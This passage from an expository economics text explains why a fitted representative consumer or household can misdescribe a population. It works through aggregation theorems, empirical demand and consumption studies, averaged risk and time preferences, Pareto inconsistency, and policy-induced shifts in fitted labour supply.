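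In 1986 Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that the theorem holds even when price changes can't alter people's relative incomes. In their proof, everyone has identical preferences and their starting stocks are multiples of each other, so one person might have 1% more of everything than her neighbour. The incomes must differ, but they can be as close to equal as one likes. If they were exactly equal, everyone would buy the same basket and one person would represent the group perfectly. In this sense the representative consumer isn't a safe approximation even for people who are nearly identical.

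Jerison's formula shows that total demand can break the rules of individual demand only if the covariance is large, so people with the same tastes and almost the same income must differ sharply in what they buy or in how they spend another pound. Their Engel curves therefore have to bend sharply over a tiny range of incomes, and the closer the incomes are, the sharper the bends. Kirman and Koch proved that textbook assumptions about individuals can't rule out such a population, but they didn't show that it plausibly describes any real one.

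The theorem matters for estimating demand from market totals, because economists use the rules of individual demand to fill gaps in their data. Lozada (2023), in *The Perils of Antitrust Econometrics*, gives the example of an earlier study of 135 kinds of breakfast cereal. A general set of demand equations for 135 products has 18,358 unknowns, far more than sales data can determine. Economists commonly reduce that number by assuming that the rules hold for the market. Symmetry alone nearly halves the number of price responses to estimate. Lozada objects that the theory justifies these rules for a household but gives almost no support for imposing them on a market.

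### Whether diversity restores them

Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu allowed any collection of people. Kirman suggested that differences between people might help save the standard model, and some economists have looked for kinds of diversity that make total demand more regular. Werner Hildenbrand started with the law of demand. Under this law, if prices change while incomes stay fixed, multiplying each price change by the change in purchases of that good and adding the results gives a negative number. When the price of tea rises by £1 and the price of coffee falls by £1, Emma and Fred's average purchases of tea rise by 1.35 and their average purchases of coffee fall by 1.35. The sum is 2.7, so their average demand breaks the law. Total demand that obeys the law also obeys the weak axiom.

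In 1983 Hildenbrand proved that total demand obeys the law if people share the same tastes and there are fewer people at each higher level of income. The proof takes a few lines. Compensated responses never cause trouble, so only the income effects $m_{ij}x_{ik}$ can. Let $\rho(y)$ be the density of people at income $y$, and let $z(y)$ be the amount that a person with income $y$ buys of the various goods, added up with any fixed set of weights, which can be negative. The law holds if the following is never negative:

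$$\int z'(y)\,z(y)\,\rho(y)\,dy = \frac12\int \frac{d\,z(y)^2}{dy}\,\rho(y)\,dy = -\frac12\int z(y)^2\,\rho'(y)\,dy .$$

The last step is integration by parts, which uses the fact that a person with no income buys nothing. If $\rho$ falls as income rises, $\rho'$ is negative, so the expression is positive. Intuitively, $z^2$ starts at zero and can't go below zero, so any fall must follow at least as large a rise at lower incomes, where there are more people. This holds whatever the shape of the individual Engel curves.

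But real income distributions usually rise to a peak at a modest income before they fall. Hildenbrand and others therefore turned to a condition they could check in surveys, which Jerison calls increasing dispersion. It holds if, when every household receives the same small sum, the households' purchases differ from each other at least as much as before. Jerison shows that with fixed income shares this is equivalent to $C$ being positive semidefinite, the condition that keeps the group's compensated demand sloping down.

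Jerison reports that French, British and American spending surveys are consistent with increasing dispersion. The result could easily have gone the other way for narrow categories of goods. If only poorer households buy a good, and they buy less of it as they get richer, their purchases become more alike. Yet the French data were consistent even with spending split into 60 categories. The surveys don't show how any household spends extra money, so the test compares households at different incomes and assumes that poorer households would spend a gain as slightly richer households already do. Increasing dispersion supports downward-sloping demand, the weak axiom and a well-behaved equilibrium, but it doesn't imply symmetry, so it doesn't give a group a utility function.

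Hildenbrand's 1983 proof still relies on rational individuals, since it needs their compensated responses to slope the right way. Jean-Michel Grandmont did without this assumption in 1992. Begin with any spending rule, including one that no utility function could produce, as long as the person spends her whole budget. Let $w_k(\ln p)$ be the share that this rule gives to good $k$ at log prices $\ln p$, with income held fixed. Then fill a population with variants of the rule. A person with the numbers $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ reacts to the prices as if each had been multiplied by $e^{a_k}$. If these numbers have density $f$, the average share is

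$$W_k(\ln p) = \int w_k(\ln p + a)\, f(a)\,da = \int w_k(u)\, f(u - \ln p)\,du .$$

In the last expression, a change in prices only shifts the density $f$ sideways. If people are very diverse, $f$ is wide and flat, so a small shift hardly changes it or the average share. If the average shares stay nearly constant and aren't close to zero, the population behaves almost exactly like one Cobb-Douglas consumer, even if nobody in it is rational.

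This takes a lot of diversity. If each $a_k$ is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average share changes by at most about $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of log price. With $\sigma = 1$, a 10% rise in a price could still move the average share by almost 4 percentage points. Reducing this to 1 point takes $\sigma = 4$, at which one standard deviation changes the price a person acts on by a factor of about 55. Some of the regularity in Grandmont's result also comes from the individuals. If each person's share of spending on a good moves in only one direction as its price rises, the same limit applies to the average size of the individual responses, so most of this very diverse population barely changes its spending shares. The theorem shows that a total can be orderly without rational individuals, so an orderly total isn't evidence that they are rational. Only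 data can settle whether real populations are diverse enough for the theorem to apply.

### Tests on national totals

The simplest test is to look for violations of revealed preference in national totals. Jerison notes that they are rare, so the limited data are often consistent with a positive representative consumer. But a country that is getting richer passes this test easily. This year's average person could usually afford last year's basket, but last year's average person could not have afforded this year's, so the sort of contradiction we saw with Emma and Fred is unlikely to appear.

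A more demanding approach estimates the demand equations and tests the rules one at a time. Deaton and Muellbauer (1980), in *An Almost Ideal Demand System*, proposed a set of equations that economists still use widely, according to the Nobel Prize (2015) background paper on Deaton's work. The share of spending that goes to good $k$ is

$$w_k = \alpha_k + \sum_j \gamma_{kj} \ln p_j + \beta_k \ln\!\left(\frac{x}{P}\right),$$

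where $x$ is total spending and $P$ is a price index. Homogeneity means that the $\gamma_{kj}$ in each equation add up to zero, and symmetry means that $\gamma_{kj} = \gamma_{jk}$. To test homogeneity, an economist estimates the equation once with relative prices only and once with one price level added. If homogeneity holds, the extra price shouldn't improve the fit. Healthcare Economist describes how Deaton and Muellbauer calculated an F-ratio, a standard measure of such improvements, for each equation.

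A study of annual British data for 1954 to 1974 rejected homogeneity for food, clothing, housing and transport, according to the study notes *Theory at Work*. Taken literally, this means that if all prices and total spending had doubled together, the British would have divided their money differently. But if each household obeys homogeneity, nobody changes what they buy when their income doubles along with all prices, so the total can't change either. Adding up households' demand therefore can't by itself explain the rejection.

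Deaton and Muellbauer suspected that the equations failed because they left out time. Once they imposed homogeneity, the errors in the failing equations tended to keep the same sign from one year to the next, as they would if people took time to adjust to new prices. The distribution of income may also explain the failure. In Muellbauer's framework, the representative income depends on inequality as well as on the mean. If inequality moves with prices and the equation leaves it out, the price coefficients will pick up some of its effect.

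National totals may not be enough to distinguish these explanations. The economist Thomas Stoker tested annual American spending totals for effects of the income distribution and found significant ones. He also found that a static model that allowed for differences between people was statistically equivalent to a simple dynamic model that didn't. Lags in individual behaviour and changes in the mix of people can therefore have similar effects on totals. Stoker adds that nobody can measure the resulting bias from totals alone.

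### Tests on household surveys

Household surveys let researchers test how aggregation changes estimates of demand. In *What Do We Learn About Consumer Demand Patterns from Micro Data?*, Blundell, Pashardes and Weber (1993) estimated demand from surveys of about 4,000 UK households a year from 1970 to 1984, then compared the results with those from several methods of aggregation.

Because Deaton and Muellbauer's equation contains a logarithm, mean income doesn't give the right national budget shares. For the earlier pair of households with £100 and £300, the right income is about £228, but an economist who has only totals would use the mean, £200. Economists call a correction for this difference an aggregation factor. If $\beta$ for food is $-0.1$, leaving the factor out overstates the food share by about 1.3 percentage points. This does little harm if the factor stays the same from year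 to year, since the constant $\alpha_k$ absorbs it. But if inequality rises or falls over the period, the estimates of how people respond to income and prices will reflect part of the change.

Blundell and colleagues concluded that totals alone are unlikely to give reliable estimates of price and income coefficients. But once they added aggregation factors, a time trend and seasonal terms, the model for totals did not always forecast worse than the household model. A model can forecast well if the mix of households keeps changing as it did before, even if its coefficients don't describe how anybody responds to a price. Building the aggregation factors also requires household data, so the improved model doesn't rely on totals alone.

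The same difficulty arises in saving decisions, which are central to macroeconomics. In the standard model, a person's consumption grows faster when interest rates are higher, because saving earns more. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures the strength of this response. If it is 1, an interest rate one percentage point higher raises the growth of a person's consumption by about one percentage point a year. The equation relating consumption growth to the interest rate is called an Euler equation, and for each person it involves the logarithm of their own consumption.

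Attanasio and Weber (1993), in *Consumption Growth, the Interest Rate and Aggregation*, compared estimates from aggregate consumption with estimates from cohorts, groups of people born in the same years. They used repeated British surveys to follow each cohort over time, which did not require the same households to be interviewed twice. The surveys also let them average the logarithms of household consumption, as the theory requires, whereas national accounts give only the logarithm of an average.

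Averaging the logarithms of households' spending can give a different growth rate from taking the logarithm of their total spending. Suppose one household spends £100 and another £400, and the next year the poorer household raises its spending to £120. Average log growth is about 9%, because the poorer household's spending grew by 18% in log terms and the other's didn't change. The total rises from £500 to £520, or about 4%. The gap between the two measures depends on how unequal the households' spending is, so whenever inequality changes, total spending grows at a different rate from the one the Euler equation describes.

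Attanasio and Weber found that the estimated elasticity was consistently lower on aggregate data than on cohort data. They rejected the standard model on the aggregate data but not on the cohort data. Averaging before taking logarithms played a major role in these differences, as did demographic changes such as family size, which national accounts don't record. An economist with only the national accounts would have concluded that people don't follow the textbook model of saving, even though much of the evidence against the model came from aggregation.

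In their companion paper, *Consumption, Productivity Growth and the Interest Rate*, Attanasio and Weber (1989) estimate the elasticity at just above 1 on cohort data and consistently lower on aggregate data. The aggregate estimates were low whether they came from the national accounts or from averages of the survey itself, so a difference between the two data sources can't fully explain the gap. They caution that their empirical estimates aren't definitive.

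That paper looks at a further cause, the turnover of generations, which would remain even if an economist took the logarithms in the right order. Suppose a country isn't growing, and its interest rate is high enough that everyone's consumption rises with age. Each year the oldest people, who consume the most, die, and young people who consume little replace them, so total consumption stays flat. In a similar country with a higher interest rate, each person's consumption grows faster, but the total is still flat. An economist with only the two totals would find no link between interest rates and consumption growth and would estimate the elasticity at zero, even though every person responds to the interest rate. Attanasio and Weber (1995) show in models with two and three generations that this turnover biases the estimate downward under plausible assumptions. The turnover also makes consumption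 seem to follow wages too closely, which economists often read as a sign that people can't borrow.

All of these comparisons involve thousands of people, and much can vary between them. A couple is a much smaller group, and theory gives a precise prediction about it. With two people, Jerison's covariance matrix reduces to

$$C = s(1-s)\,(m_1 - m_2)(\tilde x_1 - \tilde x_2)^{\mathsf T},$$

where $s$ is one partner's share of income, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the partners' marginal propensities to consume, and $\tilde x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$ are their adjusted demands. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the same row, so it has rank one. A couple's Slutsky matrix should therefore be a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one.

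Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derive a condition of this kind from what they call the collective setting. They assume only that partners have their own preferences and reach efficient decisions, meaning that no other choice would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Each partner's influence can depend on prices and on who earns what. For any fixed balance of influence, the couple acts like one consumer and has a symmetric Slutsky matrix. A price change can also shift the balance, which adds only a matrix of rank one to the symmetric matrix because the balance is a single number. The condition restricts demand only if there are at least five goods, because with fewer goods any demand that satisfies adding up and homogeneity also satisfies it.

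They tested these predictions on a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. Symmetry failed for couples but not for people living alone. Income pooling, the assumption that only a couple's total income matters and not who receives it, also failed for couples. A change in British child benefit in the late 1970s offers another way to examine that assumption. Couples did satisfy the weaker conditions of the collective setting in every test. Single people and couples answered the same surveys, so faulty records or a poor choice of demand equation would probably have made symmetry fail for both. More likely, a couple's choices combine two sets of preferences. The collective conditions are easier to satisfy than symmetry, though, so meeting them supports this account of how couples decide less strongly than failing symmetry counts against treating a couple as one person.

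## Can the fitted agent have preferences that nobody holds?

An economist can usually fit one utility function to a couple's purchases, even when those purchases combine two sets of preferences. The function may describe preferences that neither partner has. It may also rank two situations one way when both partners rank them the other way. Both problems can arise even if everyone is rational and the economist measures everything correctly.

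### Averaging two attitudes to risk

Suppose Grace and Hugh will share the benefit of any money they win, so each gets utility from the same amount $x$. A common way to describe attitudes to risk is the utility function

$$V(x, a) = \frac{x^{1-a} - 1}{1-a}.$$

The number $a$ is the person's relative risk aversion. If $x$ rises by 1%, the value of one more pound falls by about $a$%. Since $a$ doesn't depend on $x$, the certain amount these people would accept in place of a gamble grows in proportion to the prize. Someone with $a = 0.5$ would swap a 50% chance of £100 for a certain £25, and a 50% chance of £10,000 for a certain £2,500.

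Grace has a risk aversion of 0.2 and Hugh has one of 0.8. The obvious way to represent them is to average their utilities. The risk aversion of the average is

$$\frac{0.2\,x^{-0.2} + 0.8\,x^{-0.8}}{x^{-0.2} + x^{-0.8}},$$

which is about 0.76 when $x$ is 0.01, 0.50 when it is 1 and 0.24 when it is 100. If $x$ is in thousands of pounds, these stakes are £10, £1,000 and £100,000. At £10, an extra pound adds 16 times as much to Hugh's utility as to Grace's, so his caution dominates the average. At £100,000 it adds 16 times as much to hers.

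The next table shows the smallest guaranteed amount, as a share of the prize, that each would accept instead of a 50% chance of winning it.

| Prize | Grace | Hugh | Average of their utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 42% | 3% | 3% |
| £1,000 | 42% | 3% | 7% |
| £100,000 | 42% | 3% | 34% |

Grace and Hugh would accept different shares of a prize instead of a 50% chance of winning it, but each would accept the same share whatever the size of the prize. The share the averaged agent would accept changes with the size of the prize. An economist who observed its choices between £10 gambles, and assumed that its risk aversion was constant like Grace's and Hugh's, would expect it to accept about £3,300 instead of a 50% chance of £100,000. It would actually require £34,000.

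Weighting Grace and Hugh differently doesn't make the average's risk aversion constant. Doubling Hugh's weight changes the stake at which Grace's influence overtakes his, but risk aversion still falls from nearly 0.8 at tiny stakes to nearly 0.2 at enormous ones.

### Which utility functions survive averaging

Jackson and Yariv use risk aversion to introduce a more general question about a family of utility functions $V(x, a)$, where $a$ is whatever people differ in, such as risk aversion or patience. They ask when the average of several members of the family is itself a member. If it isn't, an economist who assumes a representative agent from the same family as the people it represents will be wrong whatever value of $a$ she picks.

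Their first theorem concerns private allocations, where each person consumes their own amount $x_i$ and the representative agent sees only the average amount. They require that for some weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, each of them below 1, some mix of people and some value $\bar a$,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i V(x_i, a_i) = V\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i x_i,\; \bar a\Big)$$

for every possible allocation. Now give person $i$ a little more. If the functions are smooth, the left-hand side rises by $\lambda_i$ times that person's marginal utility, and the right-hand side rises by $\lambda_i$ times the representative's. The two marginal utilities must therefore be equal. But the representative's average also depends on what everybody else has, which has no effect on person $i$'s marginal utility. So the representative's marginal utility can't change with the average, and everyone's marginal utility must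 be the same constant. Jackson and Yariv prove, without assuming smoothness, that the condition holds if and only if

$$V(x, a) = c \cdot x + h(a).$$

Everyone must be indifferent to risk and value each extra unit equally. People can differ only in the constant $h(a)$, which doesn't affect their choices.

This rules out almost every utility function in macroeconomics, partly because the requirement is so strict. The representative's utility has to match the group's average utility however unequally the group divides its consumption. Suppose two people both have a risk aversion of 0.5, and one has £1 while the other has £9. Their average utility is the same as if each had £4, but the representative's utility is based on their average consumption of £5. So even two people with identical tastes fail the requirement. Eisenberg's representative consumer avoids this problem because its utility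 for a total assumes that the group divides that total in the best way for its members, weighted by income. Economists who assume well-functioning markets can make a similar move, but the theorem doesn't show how large their error would be if that assumption were wrong.

Their second theorem is for common alternatives, where everyone gets the same $x$, as Grace and Hugh do. Examples include a household's shared savings and a town's spending on parks. The representative now has to satisfy $\sum_i \lambda_i V(x, a_i) = V(x, \bar a)$ for every mix of people. Under mild conditions, this is possible if and only if

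$$V(x, a) = h(a)\,f(x) + g(x),$$

where $h$ always rises or always falls with $a$. For instance, if residents value a park of size $x$ at $a\sqrt{x}$ and each pays a tax proportional to $x$, then a resident with $a = 0.2$ and one with $a = 0.8$ average to a resident with $a = 0.5$. The intuition is geometric. As $a$ varies, the functions $V(\cdot, a)$ trace out a curve in the space of functions. Averaging two of them gives a point on the chord between them. If the curve contains all its own chords it must be a straight line, and the formula describes a straight line. The curve for constant relative risk aversion bends.

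Jackson and Yariv point out an important exception. An average of concave functions is concave, so if economists assume only that people dislike risk, the average of Grace's and Hugh's utility functions belongs to the same class as its members, though its risk aversion isn't constant. For common alternatives, then, an economist can avoid the problem by fitting a more flexible utility function. But a flexible function can still describe tastes that no member has. In the logit model of product choice, for example, the representative consumer likes variety even if each shopper buys only one product.

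Giving the representative the average of everyone's estimated $a$ works only under even stricter conditions. For private allocations, $h$ must also be a straight line, and for common alternatives, the utility function must have the form $a f(x) + g(x)$. The average of Grace's and Hugh's risk aversion is 0.5, and a person with that figure would accept 25% of any prize. An agent with the average of their utilities would accept 3%, 7% or 34%, depending on the prize.

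### A stand-in household with impossible tastes

The fitted agent can look strange even when every household has the same preferences. An, Chang and Kim (2009), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy*, simulated such an economy and then fitted a single household to its totals.

They were trying to explain an old puzzle. Many macroeconomic models have one stand-in household that gets utility from consumption $c$ and dislikes hours of work $h$:

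$$\frac{c^{1-\sigma} - 1}{1-\sigma} - \psi\,\frac{h^{1+\gamma}}{1+\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is positive, each extra hour of work is worse than the one before. If $\sigma$ is positive, each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before. A household that is choosing well must meet three conditions, which balance work against consumption within a quarter, consumption now against consumption later, and leisure now against leisure later.

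When An and colleagues estimated these conditions on US totals for 1964 to 2003, they got odd results similar to those of earlier researchers. The condition for work and consumption within a quarter gave a $\gamma$ of about −0.5, so the stand-in household minds each extra hour of work less than the last and often works longer when wages are low. Estimating all three conditions together gave a slightly negative $\sigma$, which would mean that the household values each extra unit of consumption more than the last. Economists often took results like these as evidence that wages don't adjust and the labour market doesn't clear.

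In the simulated economy, all prices are flexible and every market clears. Each household has $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2.5$, but households differ in productivity, which rises and falls unpredictably, and they can't insure against this. They can borrow at most about half of an average worker's annual earnings. They work either a third of their available time or not at all.

An and colleagues first tested their method on an economy with only one household. With 640 quarters of data, they estimated $\sigma = 1.01$ and $\gamma = 2.65$, close to the true values. When they used totals from the economy with many households, they estimated $\gamma$ at −0.14, −0.24 or −0.01, depending on which conditions they used. Using the condition for consumption over time, they estimated $\sigma$ at 0.64. They also tested whether any single household choosing optimally could have produced the totals, and with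 640 quarters the test rejected this in 98 cases out of 100.

The problem arises when households can choose whether to work but not how many hours. A household that can set its hours works until one more hour isn't worth the wage, so its hours reveal how much it minds working. A household with only two options may strongly prefer the one it takes, so its choice reveals less. Total hours then depend on how many households are close to switching, which depends on the distribution of savings and productivity across the population. That distribution changes over the business cycle, but the stand-in household has no equivalent of it.

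The two restrictions cause this only in combination. When households could choose their hours but still couldn't insure themselves, the method recovered their preferences fairly accurately, because nearly everyone's consumption and hours moved together. When they could insure themselves but still faced the all-or-nothing choice, a single agent also fitted well. It was a planner who weighted every household equally and sent the most productive people to work. But even this planner's preferences about work differ from the households'. The planner's dislike of work rises in proportion to the number of people working, while each household's would rise much faster than its own hours.

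The simulation shows that aggregation alone can produce a representative household with absurd preferences, but not that this happened in the American data. Output in the simulated economy fluctuated only about 63% as much as American output, although the relative sizes of the movements in consumption, hours and wages were close to the real ones. An and colleagues think it highly plausible that aggregation, changing preferences and markets that don't clear all played some part.

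### Averaging two degrees of patience

Economists usually assume that a person multiplies a benefit by a constant discount factor for each period she has to wait for it. Suppose Ivy's discount factor is 0.5 and Jack's is 0.9, and they can jointly have 10 units of utility now or 13 a period later. To Ivy the 13 is worth only 6.5 now, so she takes the 10. To Jack it is worth 11.7, so he waits. If both options move two periods into the future, Ivy compares 2.5 with about 1.6 and Jack compares 8.1 with about 9.5. Neither changes their choice, however far the options move, because the delay multiplies both of a person's values by the same number.

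An agent that maximizes the average of their utilities does reverse its preference. It values 13 one period from now at $13 \times 0.7 = 9.1$, so it takes 10 now. When the same choice is two periods away, it values the 10 at 5.3 and the 13 at about 5.55, so it prefers to wait.

The average's discount factor for period $t$ is $\tfrac12(0.5^t + 0.9^t)$. A benefit loses 30% of its value when it is delayed from now to the next period, then 24%, 19% and 16% of its remaining value with each further period of delay. The loss shrinks towards Jack's 10% because Ivy hardly cares about distant periods, so Jack's view counts for more and more of the average. Economists call this pattern present bias. Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that it always appears when a group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, the members share the same utility function within a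 period, and at least two members with positive weight have different discount factors.

One special case gives a well-known formula. If the discount factors in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

$$\int_0^1 \delta^t \, d\delta = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

This is hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of people who make patient plans and then break them, but here it describes a population in which nobody does so. A population of identical, present-biased people would show a similar pattern, so an economist who saw only average behaviour would struggle to tell the two populations apart.

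Differences in patience are probably common. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50% more remaining years of life than he can, because women live longer and tend to marry older men. Such a couple could disagree about how much to save even if each spouse's preferences are consistent.

One might try to repair the average by giving it a constant discount factor of 0.7, halfway between Ivy's and Jack's. It would then never reverse a choice. But offer it the following options:

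| | Value to Ivy (0.5) | Value to Jack (0.9) | Value to an agent with 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 now and 100 in two periods | 73 | 129 | 97 |
| 140 in one period | 70 | 126 | 98 |

Ivy prefers the first option because it gives 48 now, and Jack prefers it because it gives 100 later. The agent with a discount factor of 0.7 chooses the second option, which neither of them prefers.

Jackson and Yariv prove that no other rule for combining preferences avoids this. Suppose a group's members have different discount factors, and the group wants a smooth utility function that respects unanimity, so that it prefers one plan to another whenever every member does. The group also wants to be time consistent, which they define by two requirements: adding the same first period to two plans must not change their ranking, and periods in which two plans are identical must not affect it. The economist Tjalling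 Koopmans had shown that a utility function with these properties must have a constant discount factor. Under Jackson and Yariv's theorem, the group can meet all these conditions only by adopting one member's preferences and ignoring everyone who differs. They also consider groups whose discount factor is not constant but that still add up discounted utility period by period. If such a group respects unanimity, its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, so it is present-biased unless one member dictates its preferences.

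Whether the group breaks its plans depends on how it weights its members when the time comes to act. *Collective intertemporal choice* separates two properties that coincide for an individual with a constant discount factor. Time consistency, in this narrower sense, means that the best plan today is still the best plan at every later date. Time invariance means that preferences stay the same when all the dates move by the same amount. Suppose Ivy and Jack plan to wait for the 13 that is three periods away. If they average their utilities afresh with equal weights when the 10 becomes available, they take it and break the plan. If they instead keep discounting everything back to the day they made the plan, Ivy's weight has shrunk to about 24% by then, and they wait. The group then keeps its plan, but its preferences move closer to Jack's every period. In both cases the group lacks one of the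 two properties, while Ivy and Jack each have both.

Voting doesn't produce a well-behaved group either. One might hope that the person with the middle discount factor would always be on the winning side and so act as the group's representative. Take three people with discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and let them vote on three plans:

| Plan | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
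| A: 10 now and 12 in one period | 16.00 | 18.40 | 20.80 |
| B: 27 in one period | 13.50 | 18.90 | 24.30 |
| C: 9 now and 19 in two periods | 13.75 | 18.31 | 24.39 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B and A beats C. The majority's preferences are cyclic even though no individual's are. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) shows that non-dictatorial voting methods generally have this problem.

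Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one subject acted as the representative, choosing payments over time for other subjects whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Just under a third chose as if they were only adding up the others' payoffs, and the rest also tried to limit inequality. Although the planners knew they were choosing for others, their choices reflected preferences that none of those people had.

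### Preferring what everyone rejects

The agent with a discount factor of 0.7 had a preference that contradicted those of both people it represented. Economists call this Pareto inconsistency. One defence is that the agent was badly fitted, since Ivy and Jack's joint choices don't follow a constant discount factor. The same defence applies to Kirman's example, the best known in consumer economics. Jerison notes that Kirman's agent matches the group's purchases only in the two situations the example compares. The harder question is whether a positive representative consumer, which predicts the group's choices exactly, can still have preferences that contradict everyone's.

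Dow and Werlang (1986) showed in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer* that the fitted agent can prefer one outcome to another even when everyone it represents prefers the reverse. They also proved that this failure, called Pareto inconsistency, is the only obstacle to reading the agent's preferences as a measure of welfare. Those preferences agree with some social welfare function, meaning a function of everyone's utility that rises when everyone's utility rises, if and only if the agent is Pareto consistent.

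A representative that agrees with a social welfare function must approve of any change that benefits everybody. Conversely, suppose the representative never contradicts a preference that everyone shares, and take two situations A and B that leave each person exactly as well off. The representative must be indifferent between them too. If it preferred B, say, then it would still prefer B after a small enough amount of money was taken from everybody there, but every person would now prefer A. The representative's utility therefore depends only on the individual utilities, and the function relating them is the social welfare function.

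In several of the cases where a representative consumer exists, it can't contradict a preference that all its members share. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) recall that Gorman's conditions also guarantee a representative with a welfare meaning, since a sum of utilities can't fall when they all rise. With Eisenberg's fixed income shares and homothetic preferences, the logarithm of the representative's utility is the income-weighted average of the logarithms of its members' utilities, so it can't fall when they all rise. The representative in the earlier tariff example was wrong about a change that hurt one person and helped another.

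Paul Samuelson identified another safe case in 1956. If income is always redistributed optimally under a social welfare function, the group buys what a single consumer with that function's preferences would buy. The converse is false, though economists sometimes assume it. Jerison's *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023) shows that a representative consumer can exist even when the distribution of income isn't optimal under any social welfare function, and that it may then be Pareto inconsistent.

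A consistent representative's preferences match some social welfare function, but not necessarily one that a government would choose. Jerison points out that for small changes the representative's preferences work much like a test of whether the winners could compensate the losers, as they do under Gorman's conditions.

### How Jerison builds a contradiction

Jerison's construction starts with two ordinary consumers, Kate and Liam. Each has £100, and bread and other goods both cost £1 a unit. Kate always spends about 81% of her income on bread. Liam always buys three loaves for every unit of other goods. Jerison picked the numbers so that if the price of bread doubles, each of them needs exactly £175 to be as well off as before. At prices in between, they need slightly different amounts. When a loaf costs £1.20, for example, Kate needs £115.90 and Liam needs £115.

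So far their representative consumer agrees with them and also needs £175 per person. Jerison then changes Kate's and Liam's tastes, but only for situations where they are worse off than at the start. In those situations, each buys much less bread than before and spends the money on other goods. The further they fall below their starting level, the less bread they buy.

This doesn't change the £175. Each penny added to the price of bread raises the income Kate needs to stay exactly as well off as at the start by a penny for each loaf she buys. The increase therefore depends only on how much bread she buys at her starting level of well-being, and Jerison hasn't changed that amount. The same is true of Liam.

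The representative's compensation works the same way, but it depends on the average amount of bread that Kate and Liam buy at the income the representative needs. As the price starts to rise, that income is between what Kate needs and what Liam needs. Kate is now slightly below her starting level, so she buys much less bread. The average falls, so the representative's compensation grows more slowly than Kate's or Liam's. Soon both have too little income, and they almost stop buying bread. Bread then hardly matters to the representative, so further price rises call for hardly any compensation.

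When the price reaches £2, the representative needs only about 12% more income to be as well off as before, while Kate and Liam each need 75% more. If each of them has £140 after the price rise, the representative prefers the new situation, but Kate and Liam both prefer the old one. The representative still predicts their total purchases exactly. Jerison checked numerically that their total demand obeys the rules of individual demand, so nobody could detect the contradiction from data on the totals, however much they had.

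Ruling out a conflict between the representative's preferences and those of everyone in the group requires information about the individuals. Jerison observes that for any smooth utility function, there is some group whose representative consumer has that function and is Pareto inconsistent. One can construct such a group by starting with people who all have that function and altering their tastes slightly.

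### How large the contradiction can be

Small contradictions are much easier to produce than large ones. In an example from Jerison's 1984 working paper, a payment of less than 0.5% of the group's total income is enough to make the representative's preferences agree with those of the people it represents. Dow and Werlang's example has a larger contradiction, but incomes in it jump as prices change, and slight changes to the example remove the contradiction.

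The large contradiction requires odd tastes. Kate and Liam give up bread for other goods when they become slightly poorer, so other goods are inferior for them, meaning that they buy less of them as they get richer. The effect is so strong that they would buy more of the other goods if the price of those goods rose. Economists call this a Giffen good, and convincing examples in real markets are rare. In a 2006 version of the paper, Jerison reports that contradictions this large are possible only if there is a Giffen good for the representative consumer itself, which an economist can look for in the totals.

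Jerison also derives a limit on how far the representative consumer can depart from a unanimous group, using no information about individual tastes. Suppose the representative always spends half its income on bread. At the original prices, with £100 a head, the group buys 50 loaves and 50 units of other goods per person. After bread doubles in price, this basket costs £150. If the group has £150 a head, it can afford its old purchases in total, so at least one member can afford their own old purchases. The members therefore can't all need more than 50% extra to be as well off as before. A similar argument shows that they can't all be content with less than 33% extra. The representative needs 41% extra, so the income it needs can't differ by more than about 6% from a figure on which everybody agrees. The argument depends on prices and budgets, which a pooled reward model doesn't have, so it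 can't show whether such a model can contradict unanimous annotators.

The representative in this example is a Cobb-Douglas consumer, and its preferences are homothetic, as they are in most macroeconomic models. Jerison applied the same reasoning to a calculation by Lucas, whose representative consumer would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise the growth rate of consumption from 3% to 6% a year. This is a surprisingly strong taste for growth, and the people the consumer represents may not share it.

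To test this, Jerison divided the future into early and late consumption and chose the dividing date and one person's tastes so that a pair of people's needs would differ as much as possible from the representative's. With the version of preferences closest to Lucas's, the two people needed just under 3.4% more lifetime wealth than the representative did. With another common version, they needed 2.2% more. The general limits for these cases are higher, at 11.8% and 9.6%, so he hasn't ruled out a larger gap, though he thinks his examples are close to the worst. Even a gap of 11.8% would be too small to account for a willingness to give up 42%.

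Jerison also finds that when everyone's income share is fixed and nobody buys less of anything as they get richer, the price changes that economists usually study can't produce large contradictions between the representative consumer and everyone in the group. So in most applied work, a representative that predicts the group's demand exactly seems unlikely to badly contradict everyone. All of Jerison's limits depend on that exact match, and most groups don't have an exact representative. He expects that a representative whose demand differs from the group's could have larger contradictions.

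## What does the fitted agent get wrong when policy changes?

Suppose 100 people live in a town where every job is full-time, so each person either works or doesn't. Fifty would work for a take-home wage of £10 an hour, and ten more would join them as it rose to £11. Above £11, each extra pound brings in only two more. For years the wage moves between £10 and £11, and employment moves between 50 and 60. An economist who has only these totals fits a model of a single worker to them. She estimates a labour supply elasticity of about 1.9, meaning that a 1% rise in take-home pay raises the amount of work by about 1.9%.

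Then an income tax cut raises take-home pay from £11 to £12. The fitted worker's elasticity implies that employment will rise from 60 to about 71, but it rises only to 62. If the economist refits the worker after the tax cut, as pay moves between £12 and £13, she gets an elasticity of about 0.4. Nobody's attitude to work has changed, but fewer people are close to taking a job at £12 or £13 than at £10 or £11, so the estimate is lower.

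More generally, let $h(w, z)$ be the work that a person with characteristics $z$ does at take-home wage $w$. The characteristics include her tastes, her savings and her skills, and $\mu_g$ is their distribution across the population under policy $g$. The total is

$$H_g(w) = \int h(w, z)\, d\mu_g(z).$$

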